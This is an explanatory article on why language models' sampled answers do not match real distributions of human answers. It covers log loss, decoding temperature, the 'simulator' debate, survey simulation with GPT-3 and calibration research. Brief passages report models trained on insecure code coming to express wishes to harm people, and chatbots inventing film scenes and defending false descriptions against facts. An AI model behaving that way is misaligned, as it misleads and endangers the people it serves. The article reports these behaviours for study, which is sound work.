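# Why language models do not reproduce the true distribution of answers, and whether this can be fixed for every prompt

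## What it means for a model's answers to match a distribution

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, assigns probabilities to text. Given some opening words, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Software picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing, adjusting it to give more probability to the words that writers used next.

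When a question has several acceptable answers, we can check whether a model gives each one as often as it should, as well as whether each reply is acceptable. Models often fail this check on frequency. A hundred people asked to name something to read will name several things, while a model may give the same reply nearly every time. This hardly matters to someone who wants one good suggestion, but it is a problem for a researcher who uses the model in place of a survey. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) describes social scientists who already use models to simulate economic games and to try out user studies and marketing interviews.

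Contestants on the American game show *Family Feud* try to guess the most common answers that 100 people gave to a survey question. One question is "Besides books, name something people read." Of the 100 people, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. *ProtoQA* (Boratko, Li and colleagues, 2020) collected 9,762 of the show's questions from fan websites, with the answers already sorted into categories. Jo trains a small model on such data to answer in the right proportions.

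The four counts add up to 98, so dividing each by 98 gives shares of 50.0%, 43.9%, 4.1% and 2.0%. These shares are a target distribution, which the answers to a question should follow. Here the target describes the reply of a random person from the group the pollsters reached, but the same question could have other targets, such as one based on the replies of British teenagers or on the hours people spend reading each thing. A model could match one of these targets without matching the others.

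### Which questions have a distribution to match

An ambiguous question has more than one acceptable answer, and the right target depends on why. With the reading question, people answer it differently. With a coin toss, the outcome is random, and the target is the coin's actual bias. Sometimes the wording has several meanings. For example, "How far is Cambridge from Boston?" has one answer in Massachusetts and another in England. A sensible target there might be the share of askers who mean each pair of towns, although a model that can reply at length could also give both distances or ask which pair is meant.

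None of this applies when a question has only one right answer and the model does not know it. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, discuss the question "When was Mark Bils born?" A model that does not know the date may spread its probability over many dates, but that spread reflects ignorance, and a date sampled from it would usually be wrong.

Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from real variety or chance, and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. The two cannot be told apart from a single model's probabilities. If a model gives the answer "road signs" a probability of 4%, the figure may reflect that 4 in 100 people give that answer, or it may be only a vague guess about what people say. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) measures aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy, or spread, of one model's output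 distribution. To measure total uncertainty, it averages over all the models consistent with the training data, weighting each by its probability given those data.

### From tokens to a whole answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. At each step the network computes a score for every token, and the softmax formula turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) warns against the common phrase "predict the next best word", because the model outputs the whole distribution and choosing a token from it is a separate step.

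By the chain rule, the probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. If "road" has a probability of 5% after the reading question, and "signs" has a probability of 80% once "road" is there, then "road signs" has a probability of 0.05 × 0.80 = 4%.

The same answer can appear as many different strings ("magazines", "Magazines", "a magazine"), so Wagner and Abend define an answer's probability as the total probability of all the strings that refer to it. Someone has to decide which strings refer to the same answer. When Boratko and colleagues collected new replies for testing models, two experts grouped each set of 100 by hand and resolved their disagreements.

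### Why log loss favors the true probabilities

Training lowers the model's average error, measured as log loss. The log loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 3.91 if it was 2%. By the chain rule of probability, the token losses add up to the loss of the whole text.

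Expected log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are accurate, not when the model is as confident as possible in the most common word. In the simplest case, there are two outcomes, magazines or anything else. If *a* is the true share of magazines and *q* is the predicted share, the expected log loss is −*a* ln *q* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope is zero only where *q* = *a*, and the curve rises on both sides, so the loss is lowest there. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives this proof and adds that the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

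The general case uses the fact that ln *x* ≤ *x* − 1, with equality only at *x* = 1. If *p* stands for the true shares and *q* for the predicted ones, the loss of predicting *p* minus the loss of predicting *q* is Σ *p* ln(*q*/*p*). This is at most Σ *p*(*q*/*p* − 1) = Σ *q* − Σ *p* = 0, with equality only when *q* = *p*, so every prediction other than *p* has a higher loss. This result is called Gibbs' inequality, and *TokenPB* (2026), a paper on robot control, uses it to reach the same conclusion.

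On the reading question, predicting the survey shares gives an average log loss of 0.918. Predicting 25% for each of the four answers gives 1.386. Predicting 97% for magazines and 1% for each of the others gives 2.318, which is far worse than the even split someone with no information would predict.

A scoring rule is any formula that grades a probability forecast against what happened. In the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if no other forecast even ties with it. (They treat scores as rewards to maximize. Most recent work flips the sign and minimizes, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.) Log loss is strictly proper. Some natural-looking rules are not:

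- The linear score is simply the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. On the reading question the true shares earn 0.44 on average, while a forecast of 100% magazines earns 0.50. The rule is improper, since it pays to exaggerate the mode, the single most probable answer.
- The zero-one score is 1 when the forecast's top answer occurs and 0 otherwise, which amounts to grading by accuracy. Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but not strictly so. Forecasts of 51% and 100% magazines both earn 0.50, so the score puts no pressure on the rest of the distribution.

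Log loss is also easier to compute, because it depends only on the probability of the text that occurred. Scores such as the Brier score, which uses squared probabilities, depend on the probability of every possible text, and there are far too many to add up. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids this sum by applying such scores one token at a time.

The guarantee holds only at the ideal minimum, which a real network with limited data only approaches. The "true" distribution in the proof is whichever one produced the training examples. As Aboulalaâ puts it, the event that the model learns to predict is "this token comes next", not "this assertion is true". If the training text contained the reading question thousands of times, with answers in the survey's proportions, log loss would push the model toward 50%, 44%, 4% and 2%, but the training text contains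 whatever people happened to write, which may not match the survey.

Training on text prediction alone yields a base model, which may continue a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training. They first train it, still using log loss, on instructions paired with responses selected for helpfulness. Then they usually train it to earn a high reward, for instance from a second model that imitates human raters, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they had at the start of this stage. A reward of this kind is not a proper scoring rule. Wagner and Abend point out that, without the penalty, the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the top-scoring response.

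### Predicting and picking

Even if a model has learned the survey shares perfectly, its answers still depend on decoding, the rule that turns the next-token distribution into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model would answer "magazines" every time. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so "magazines" would come up in about half of the replies.

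Whether greedy or sampled answers are better depends on the aim. If the aim is to agree with a randomly chosen respondent, always answering "magazines" succeeds 50% of the time, and no other rule does better. Drawing from the target distribution succeeds only when the draw matches the respondent's answer, which has probability 0.500² + 0.439² + 0.041² + 0.020², or about 44%. But if the aim is to simulate a survey, greedy answers are useless, because even a thousand of them would include no "newspapers".

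Temperature is a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 1 nothing changes, and as *T* approaches 0 the result approaches greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. At *T* = 0.5 every probability is squared before the rescaling, and the answers to the reading question become about 56% magazines, 43% newspapers, 0.4% road signs and 0.1% billboards. The two leading answers change little, while the two rare ones lose at least nine tenths of their share. These figures assume that each answer is one token. In longer answers, temperature acts on each token in turn, which generally gives a different result from applying it to the probabilities of whole answers.

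Temperature cannot change the order of the probabilities, as Jo notes. If a model ranks newspapers above magazines, no setting will put that right.

Another common rule, top-*p*, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold and deletes the rest. At a threshold of 0.9, it keeps magazines and newspapers and deletes road signs and billboards. People use such rules because ordinary replies are long. Aboulalaâ takes 3% as a typical combined probability for the implausible tokens at each step. At that rate, a 500-token reply drawn without a cutoff will almost certainly include at least one of them, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

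Users have less control over decoding than they once did. DeepSeek still lets them set the temperature, and its guide *The Temperature Parameter* recommends 0.0 for coding and mathematics and 1.5 for creative writing. Google ignores any temperature or top-*p* value sent to Gemini 3.6 Flash and plans to return an error in future models. Anthropic already returns an error for non-default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and the same restriction applies to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its guide *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Nobody outside the company can correct the distribution of such a model by adjusting the decoding.

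### Measuring the distance

Total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each answer. A model that always answers "magazines" gives that answer a probability of 100% when the target gives it 50%, so half of the probability has to move, and the distance is 0.50. Drawing from the target gives a distance of 0. The maximum is 1, when the two distributions have no answer in common.

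Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra expected log loss from predicting with one distribution, *q*, when outcomes follow another, *p*. It equals Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), which is never negative, as proved above. At temperature 0.5, the expected log loss on the reading question is 1.025 instead of 0.918, so the divergence from the target is 0.107. For the model that always answers "magazines", the divergence is infinite because the model assigns probability zero to answers that 49 of the 98 respondents gave. Swapping the two distributions can change the divergence. If the outcomes were always "magazines" and the predictions followed the survey, it would be only 0.69.

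| How the answer comes about | Magazines | Newspapers | Road signs | Billboards | Agrees with a random respondent | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the target | 50.0% | 43.9% | 4.1% | 2.0% | 44% | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 56.2% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 47% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Temperature 2 | 41.2% | 38.6% | 11.8% | 8.3% | 38% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
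| Top-*p* at 0.9 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 0% | 0% | 47% | 0.06 | infinite |
| Always the mode | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | infinite |

The two measures can rank distributions differently, so whether a method brings a model "closer" to human answers depends on the measure. Temperature 0.5 is closer to the survey than temperature 2 by total variation distance, but farther by KL divergence, which heavily penalizes making rare answers nearly disappear. Neither measure accounts for some answers being more alike than others. For replies on a scale, such as "a top priority" down to "should not be done", Jo uses Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far probability must move along the scale.

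Even a model that draws perfectly from the survey shares will, by chance, usually answer "magazines" between about 40 and 60 times in 100 replies, so a small gap in a small sample is weak evidence that a model doesn't match the survey.

### Three distributions a model might aim at

The text distribution is how often each continuation would appear in writing like the model's training data. The event distribution is how often each outcome occurs in the world, including how often people would give each answer if asked. The response distribution is what a model should output if it is meant to give the single best answer, and it usually puts all the probability on one answer.

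For the reading question, the survey shares estimate the event distribution. If the best answer is the one most people give, the response distribution is 100% magazines. The text distribution is harder to determine because it depends on what tends to follow those words wherever they appear, including in transcripts of the show. Wagner and Abend, who draw this distinction and call the text distribution the "completion distribution", argue that the three often conflict and that researchers regularly confuse them.

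## The case that a model reproduces what people would write

People wrote most of the text that a base model learns to predict. If training succeeds, the model's probabilities match the distribution of that text, and a researcher who wants to know how people answer a question can sample the model many times instead of interviewing many people. A 2022 essay called such models "simulators", and the view goes by that name. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic defend a recent version of it in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026).

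### From single tokens to whole texts

The argument starts from log loss, which rewards accurate next-token probabilities. By the chain rule, a model that has the right probability at every step also has the right probability for the whole text. A perfect predictor that samples each token from its predicted probabilities therefore produces every text as often as the source of its training data does. No real model is perfect, but supporters expect samples to become harder to tell from human writing as the loss falls.

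Training on text prediction also creates no pressure toward safe answers. The loss is computed by comparing each prediction with a word that somebody has already written. The model doesn't generate text at this stage, so it can't lower the loss by producing text that is easy to predict.

Supporters compare the trained model to the laws of physics, which govern every student who sits an exam but aren't to blame when one fails. Likewise, the model is a rule for continuing text, and the opinions in a sample belong to whichever writer or character fits the prompt. The same model can continue a doctor's lecture or a quack's advertisement, and it will give false answers wherever the likely writer would be wrong.

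### An average over possible writers

A set of notes on the theory, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, puts the view into a formula. If *w* stands for a possible writer, the prediction is an average over writers:

P(next token | prompt) = Σ P(*w* | prompt) × P(next token | *w*, prompt)

The weights come from Bayes' rule:

P(*w* | prompt) = P(*w*) × P(prompt | *w*) / P(prompt)

A type of writer has more influence on the model's answer if that type is common in the training text and likely to write the words in the prompt.

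Suppose, using invented figures, that only two kinds of people answer the reading question, and that they name only newspapers or magazines. Older writers produce 25% of the text and name newspapers 80% of the time. Younger writers produce 75% and name newspapers 30% of the time. The prediction for newspapers is then 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 42.5%. If the question follows a sentence about the writer's grandchildren, which older writers are nine times as likely as younger writers to write, the ratio of older to younger writers becomes 9 × 0.25 to 0.75, so the weights change to 75% and 25%.

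| Text before the question | Weight of older writers | Newspapers | Magazines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| One clue | 75% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Two independent clues of equal strength | 96% | 78.2% | 21.8% |

More clues bring the figure closer to 80%, the share among older writers, but never past it. A prompt of this kind can only change how much weight the model gives to the writers it has already learned.

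The weight on each group of writers also changes as the model writes. If the model answers the bare question with "newspapers", the weight of older writers rises from 25% to 47% for everything that follows, and if it answers "magazines", the weight falls to 9%. The average over the two possible answers is still 25%, so sampling an answer favors neither group. To sample a population, a researcher has to start a new conversation for each answer, because answers from one conversation resemble answers from one person unless the prompt presents them as replies from different people.

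*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* concedes that a model's output can be divided into writers in more than one way. Suppose that, after a prompt about the results of 100 coin tosses, a model gives all heads and all tails more probability than a fair coin would. We can describe its output as a mixture of a fair coin and two trick coins, as one odd coin that behaves fairly about 90% of the time, or as a vast number of processes that each print one fixed sequence. All three descriptions give the same probabilities, so the choice between them does not affect how often each answer appears. It does matter when critics of the simulator view ask whether a model "really" contains writers.

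### Conditioning as the remedy

On this view, when a model gives the wrong spread of answers to an ambiguous question, the prompt is the first thing to check. Without context, the reading question could come from a game-show transcript, an English lesson or a joke, and these tend to contain different answers. The remedy is to add text that makes the intended source more probable than the others, which is called conditioning.

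The fullest treatment is *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which is mainly about getting useful work safely from models more powerful than those of its day. It compares the training data to the output of a camera, where the camera is the whole process by which events in the world lead somebody to write something, the text reaches the internet, and developers collect and filter it. A good predictor has to model both the world and this camera, not just individual authors, because what people write depends on their surroundings.

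A user can therefore condition a model only on text, never directly on a fact. Starting a prompt with "New York Times" makes it more likely that the text comes from that newspaper, but many other pages contain the same words. Similarly, in a survey prompt, the sentence "I am a 60-year-old nurse from Ohio" selects people who would write that sentence, and they may differ from 60-year-old nurses in Ohio generally.

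A small change to a prompt can greatly change what a model writes. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. With the words "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, it wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. These were single samples from a fine-tuned model at temperature 0, so they only illustrate the idea. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that nobody can tell from the second text whether it was the model's best attempt or an imitation of a report that claims too much.

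Extra detail can also mislead. If a prompt mentions that a man is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, a model that knows little about him might infer that he is going home to his family. A model that knows he grew up there might infer an earthquake. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests several ways to gain control:

- Developers could label training texts with their date and web address, so that users could later ask for text from a particular source.
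- Users could add several observations that would rarely occur together in fiction or parody, such as a publication date other than April 1 and news coverage from reliable outlets.
- Developers could fine-tune the model on examples, which can act as a kind of conditioning too.

Another risk with an improbable prompt is that the model may give more weight to the possibility that somebody made the text up to get an answer, and then continue it as a made-up prompt.

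Marks and colleagues extend the reasoning to chatbots. In their account, text prediction produces a model that can simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example shifts the weights toward the sort of character who would give the reply in that example. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code also start to express a wish to harm people, since malicious people are more likely to write such code. Training on the same replies does not have this broad effect when the request explicitly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, but if it is right, someone who asks an assistant the reading question a hundred times is sampling one character and has little reason to expect the answers to vary as much as those of a hundred people.

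### Asking GPT-3 how Americans vote

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) is an early test of conditioning on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The paper defines algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which a model's links between ideas, attitudes and social background mirror those in human groups. It sets four minimum criteria, without numerical thresholds. Readers should not be able to tell the answers from human ones, and they should be able to infer the respondent's background from an answer. Each answer should also follow naturally from the background, and the answers together should show the same patterns as human data.

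People who write online are not a random sample of voters, so the weight a model gives each group would be wrong for a survey even if each group's answers were right. To correct for this, Argyle and colleagues turned the background of each real survey respondent into a short first-person story and gave the stories to GPT-3 one at a time. This method, which they call silicon sampling, replaces the model's weights with the survey's. In the invented example above, if older and younger people were equally common in the population, the corrected figure for newspapers would be 55% instead of 42.5%. The correction helps only if the model's answers for each group are accurate.

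Their main study used data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, for three presidential elections. The stories gave up to ten facts about each person, including race, age, party, ideology and church attendance, and ended with "In 2016, I voted for" or the equivalent for another year. The team then measured the probability of each candidate's name, adding together the probabilities of variants such as "Donald" and "TRUMP".

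| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Same vote, all respondents | Same vote, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

With two outcomes, the total variation distance is the difference between the two shares, so it ranges from 0.01 to 0.06. The largest gap is for the 2020 election, which was held after GPT-3's training text ended. The correlation between individual votes was between 0.90 and 0.94 across all respondents. Among pure independents, it was 0.31 and 0.41 in the two earlier elections and 0.02 in 2020.

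The overall match is impressive for a model not trained on the task, but it is weaker evidence about distributions than it looks. To compare individual votes, the team counted any probability above 50% as a Republican vote, which tests only the mode. Party and ideology also largely determine the answer, and agreement among strong partisans was 97%. Independents' votes are less predictable, but the low agreement among them does not show that the probabilities were wrong, since even a perfect forecast for someone who is truly undecided would be right only half the time. A better test would compare the average probability with the actual vote share among independents.

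In another study, GPT-3 wrote lists of four words describing Democrats and Republicans in place of 2,107 survey respondents. Human judges thought people had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the real ones. They guessed the list writer's party correctly 52.8% of the time for GPT-3 and 60.1% for people, compared with 33% by chance. A third study gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and asked for the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human data by an average of only −0.026, although positive and negative differences can cancel out in an average. These two studies used a temperature of 0.7, which makes common answers more common.

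### Calibration over meanings

Log loss is computed on tokens, so it is not obvious that minimizing it should produce sensible probabilities for meanings, which people can word in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a theory of when it does. They sample many replies to a question and group those that mean the same, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. The model's confidence is the share of replies in the largest group. If the model is calibrated, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

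Suppose a model's confidence in its top answer is 70% on a set of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Scaling down the probability of every wording of that answer until the total reaches 60% would cut the expected log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. The wordings within each meaning would keep their relative probabilities, so nothing else in the loss would change. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction based on its confidence alone would lower the loss.

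The next step is to assume that training on text prediction already finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. Whether this correction is easy to learn depends on the question. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely, it may have to change the probability of a first token such as "It's" or "The". To do that, the network must estimate, before writing anything, how likely its reply is to end up at "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the correction if such estimates were available throughout the reply. They have only partial proofs that training would find this correction.

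The theory predicts good calibration when base models answer directly but poor calibration when they reason step by step, because the final answer then depends on working the model has not yet done. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards. The team tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question, they gave the model a prompt with five worked examples and drew 50 replies at temperature 1.

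Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others. The team also trained small add-ons to predict a model's answers from the question alone. When the add-on predicted well, the model's calibration error tended to be low, as the theory predicts.

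This is the best evidence that training on text prediction can produce accurate probabilities over meanings without anyone aiming for them. It doesn't show that a model matches a whole distribution, for three reasons. First, each question had one right answer, so the spread reflected the model's uncertainty rather than variety among people. Second, the test covers only the top answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues consider calibration over all the answers too strong a property to expect in general. Third, the test averages over questions. On opinion questions, a model could pass by giving the top answer 70% both where 90% of people choose it and where 50% do, even though its total variation distance would be at least 0.20 on each question.

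The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. When many people write the same mistake, a good predictor of their text will repeat it confidently.

### Why long answers drift

The chain-rule argument covers texts of any length, but small errors add up. During training, the model always continues human text, but when it generates a reply it continues its own, so one odd token can lead to more. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this effect in base models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared the entropy of the models' samples with the log loss on human text, which should be equal if the model is calibrated. When the models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up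 to 1,024 tokens, the entropy rose well above the log loss, and the gap grew as the text went on.

Larger models did little better on ordinary prose. Cao and colleagues calculate that at a rate of improvement typical for text, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. The error fell faster with model size on computer code, where rare tokens are less common. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives a worst-case limit on the gap that grows faster than the length of the text, so in theory, too, a low log loss is only a weak guarantee. Such drift has little room to build up in a survey answer of a few words, but much more in a simulated interview of several pages.

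### What the view takes for granted

Even for short answers, a match with people needs four conditions:

- The model is a base model, or at least one whose later training also used log loss. In one family that Nakkiran and colleagues compared, a version trained only to imitate example replies stayed better calibrated than one trained further on preferences.
- The software draws at temperature 1 without a cutoff. At the 0.7 that Argyle and colleagues used in two of their studies, an answer with a probability of 10% against a single rival at 90% would appear only about 4% of the time.
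- The prompt fixes the population. Without a stated group, the answers follow the mix of people who tend to write such text. The wording also has to be familiar enough that the model has learned what usually follows it.
- The text reports the world faithfully. Newspapers print stories about lottery winners and seldom about losing tickets, so a perfect predictor of news stories would make winning look far more common than it is. More data of the same kind would only make it reproduce that imbalance more exactly.

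## The case that predicting text is not simulating the world

Critics of the simulator view agree that a base model learns the patterns of human writing, but they deny that it therefore simulates whatever situation a prompt describes. In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, Beth Barnes describes a prompt asking for the result of an expensive experiment that nobody has carried out. If such a text appeared in the training data, somebody would have invented the result, so the best prediction is an invented result, whatever the real experiment would show. Barnes had also met people who thought that, instead of hacking somebody's computer, they could prompt a perfect language model to act as a terminal on it and read off the secrets. By the same reasoning, the model might print only what a person faking such a session would write.

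If this is right, a model could predict text perfectly and still give answers in proportions that match neither the world nor what people would say if asked.

### One prompt, many possible writers

The forum post *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* (2023) uses an invented news story that opens with "After John McCain was seen bartending at a seedy nightclub". From a few quick samples, the post estimates that an OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, gave about a 90% probability that the story came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, with the rest spread over other newspapers and other kinds of writer. Even many words later, when *The Onion* is almost certain, the model presumably still can't identify which *Onion* writer produced the story or when. The next-token distribution averages over all these possibilities, so it does not describe what one writer in one simulated reality would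 write next.

Defenders of the simulator view replied in the comments that they had never meant a single simulation. One said the model simulates a distribution over worlds, which narrows as the prompt supplies more information. The critic agreed that the original essay meant this, but said that people usually use the word "simulation" differently. Someone who worked on *Conditioning Predictive Models* said the team had preferred "predictor" for much the same reasons, and saw the disagreement as one of terminology. Both sides therefore accept the mixture formula, in which the prediction is an average over possible writers.

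### Confident reviews of films that do not exist

In early 2023 another critic asked ChatGPT to review invented films in the voices of famously truthful characters, such as Spock from *Star Trek*. ChatGPT wrote confident reviews, although a faithful simulation of Spock would presumably have admitted that he had never heard of the film. The training data may explain this. People who have not seen a film seldom write about it, and hardly anybody asks about a film that does not exist, so the data contain many opinions and few admissions of ignorance.

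Defenders of the simulation view reply that the model is simulating Spock in a world where the film exists. A request for his review implies that he has watched the film, and because Spock is fictional, no particular world is the right one to simulate. The reply is fair, but it explains the output only after the output is known. Almost any output is an accurate simulation of some world, and predicting which one requires asking what kinds of text resemble the prompt and who writes them.

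Models also invent things when nobody asks them to play a role. In a column in The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher describes asking ChatGPT about a scene with a reference to Hitler in the film *Good Will Hunting*. The film has no such scene, but ChatGPT described one in vivid detail. The researcher's group then asked five leading models about nonexistent scenes in films and novels, and found that a model may defend its false description even when the user challenges it with facts. These models were assistants, so their training after text prediction may also have contributed to these errors.

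Barnes describes a related error. A prompt included the title of a blog post about language models but not its text. When asked what the post said about the history of the field, the model summarized a passage that wasn't there. Barnes suspects this happens partly because many documents lose some of their text when developers collect them for training, for instance because it was inside an image. In those documents, discussing a passage that is missing is a normal way for the text to continue.

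### What the two sides still dispute

The mixture formula describes a perfect predictor, but the critics point out that a model can predict almost perfectly and still generate terrible text. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* imagines adding a special token that never occurs in human writing to a good model. The model gives this token a probability of 1% at every step and, once it has appeared, repeats it forever. Because the token never appears in the training data, the only penalty during training is the wasted 1%, which raises the log loss by 0.01 per token. But a sample of 1,000 tokens has a 99.996% chance of including the token, and everything after it is worthless. For a three-token answer, the chance is only 3%.

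Another example is a cryptographic hash, a code that is easy to compute from a text but infeasible to turn back into the text. Suppose that every training document starts with a hash and continues with the matching text. A simulator of the writer could choose a text, compute its hash and print the two in order. Next-token training gives a model almost no reason to work this way, because the model has to predict each hash before it sees the text. The model would instead print a random hash followed by an unrelated text. Each would look normal by itself, but the two would almost never match.

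Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what someone writes can be harder than writing it. Someone can write the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves, just by multiplying them. A model would have to factor the product to predict the primes. If it can't, its best option is to spread its probability over many candidates, even though only one continuation is right. This spread comes from the model's inability to factor the product rather than from variety among writers.

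A comment under Yudkowsky's post suggests a compromise of calling the network a predictor when it only outputs probabilities and a simulator when software repeatedly samples from it. This settles the vocabulary, but people still disagree about which picture is more misleading. Defenders of the term "simulator" say it separates the model from the characters it writes and prevents confused questions, such as whether the model is an agent that wants to lower its loss. Barnes replies that the term encourages people to reason about physics or the real world when they should be asking what is in the training data.

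For a short answer to a familiar kind of question, the two descriptions predict the same frequencies. They are more likely to differ on long outputs and on prompts unlike anything in the training data, where Barnes doubts that a correct continuation is even well defined.

### Three answers from one coin

Wagner and Abend object that even if a model matches the text distribution exactly, the user may want the event distribution or the response distribution, which can differ from the text distribution.

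Their example is a coin that favors heads. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time. If people report every heads but only half of the tails, 100 tosses produce 70 reports of heads and 15 of tails. Heads then makes up 82% of the reports, and a base model learns that figure. If people instead find tails more newsworthy and report it at twice the rate of heads, the share of heads falls to 54%. Anyone who knows the reporting rates can correct for them, but no one can work out the rates from the reports alone.

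If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a witness who sees every toss and reports it faithfully will say heads 70% of the time, so the text distribution equals the event distribution. A model's predictions can match the coin in this way only if the prompt establishes that the writer saw the toss and reports whatever happened.

The best strategy for guessing an unseen toss is to always say heads, just as always answering "magazines" agrees with the most survey respondents. People often vary their guesses anyway, as Wagner and Abend acknowledge, so a perfect imitation of human guessers would sometimes say tails.

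| Who writes the answer | Heads | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| People who mention every heads and half of the tails | 82% | Text |
| A witness who reports every toss | 70% | Event (and text) |
| A guesser who wants to be right | 100% | Response |

The mixture formula can account for this argument if it averages over what writers know and want, as well as who they are. Wagner and Abend's version uses Bayes' rule to weight each aim, as it does each type of writer. If, given the prompt, the writer is equally likely to be the witness or the guesser, a perfect text predictor would output heads 85% of the time, which is neither the coin's bias nor the best guess.

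The same rule explains how developers and users can change the answer. Developers can train the model on rewards, which changes how common each aim is, or on instructions and responses, which changes which aim goes with which prompt. Users can add worked examples to the prompt, which makes it more typical of a writer who follows those examples.

Different kinds of training, and different prompts, can therefore target different distributions. Training on raw text targets the distribution of text, while training on instruction examples and rewards targets good responses. Similarly, the unfinished sentence "Paris is the capital of" is a request for a continuation, while a question about the same fact, followed by "A:", is a request for a response. A few solved examples before the question make that clearer. Even a base model, which has had no post-training, will answer confidently if it predicts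 text well and its training text contains questions followed by confident answers, so a narrow spread of answers to a question is not always a fault.

Wagner and Abend illustrate the difference with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". A model that continues this phrase should write "are" as often as people do. If the prompt instead quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next, the right answer is always the more common word. There is no reason to expect the two results to agree, but earlier researchers compared them and treated the gap as a failure of prompting.

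Wagner and Abend conclude that nobody should read a model's token probabilities as the probabilities of events. The 2026 version of their paper, *Express Your Doubts*, recommends asking the model to write out its probabilities instead. They concede that their three-distribution scheme is coarse and that the training text may not follow one stable distribution.

### What people leave out

The reporting rates for the coin were invented, but researchers have measured the same effect, called reporting bias, in real text. People tend to say only as much as a listener needs, so they leave out what everyone knows and mention what is unusual. They usually don't mention that a banana is yellow, but they do mention that one is green, because it isn't ready to eat. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana"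 in Google's collection of digitized books, which means it makes up 81% of the uses of the two phrases.

To test whether models inherit the bias, Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colors, and turned the ratings into a color distribution for each object. In books, they found a color word directly before the object's name in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical color, such as carrots, and in 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any color, such as cars. We would expect this difference if writers leave out colors that are obvious.

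The team gave 14 text-only models sentences such as "Most bananas are" and recorded the probability of each color. The models' color distributions had an average correlation of 0.63 with the counts from books and only 0.40 to 0.43 with the human ratings. The models had learned how people write about objects better than how the objects look. The team also trained a small network to predict colors from each model's internal representations. In that test, CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, came closer to the human ratings than the text-only models did.

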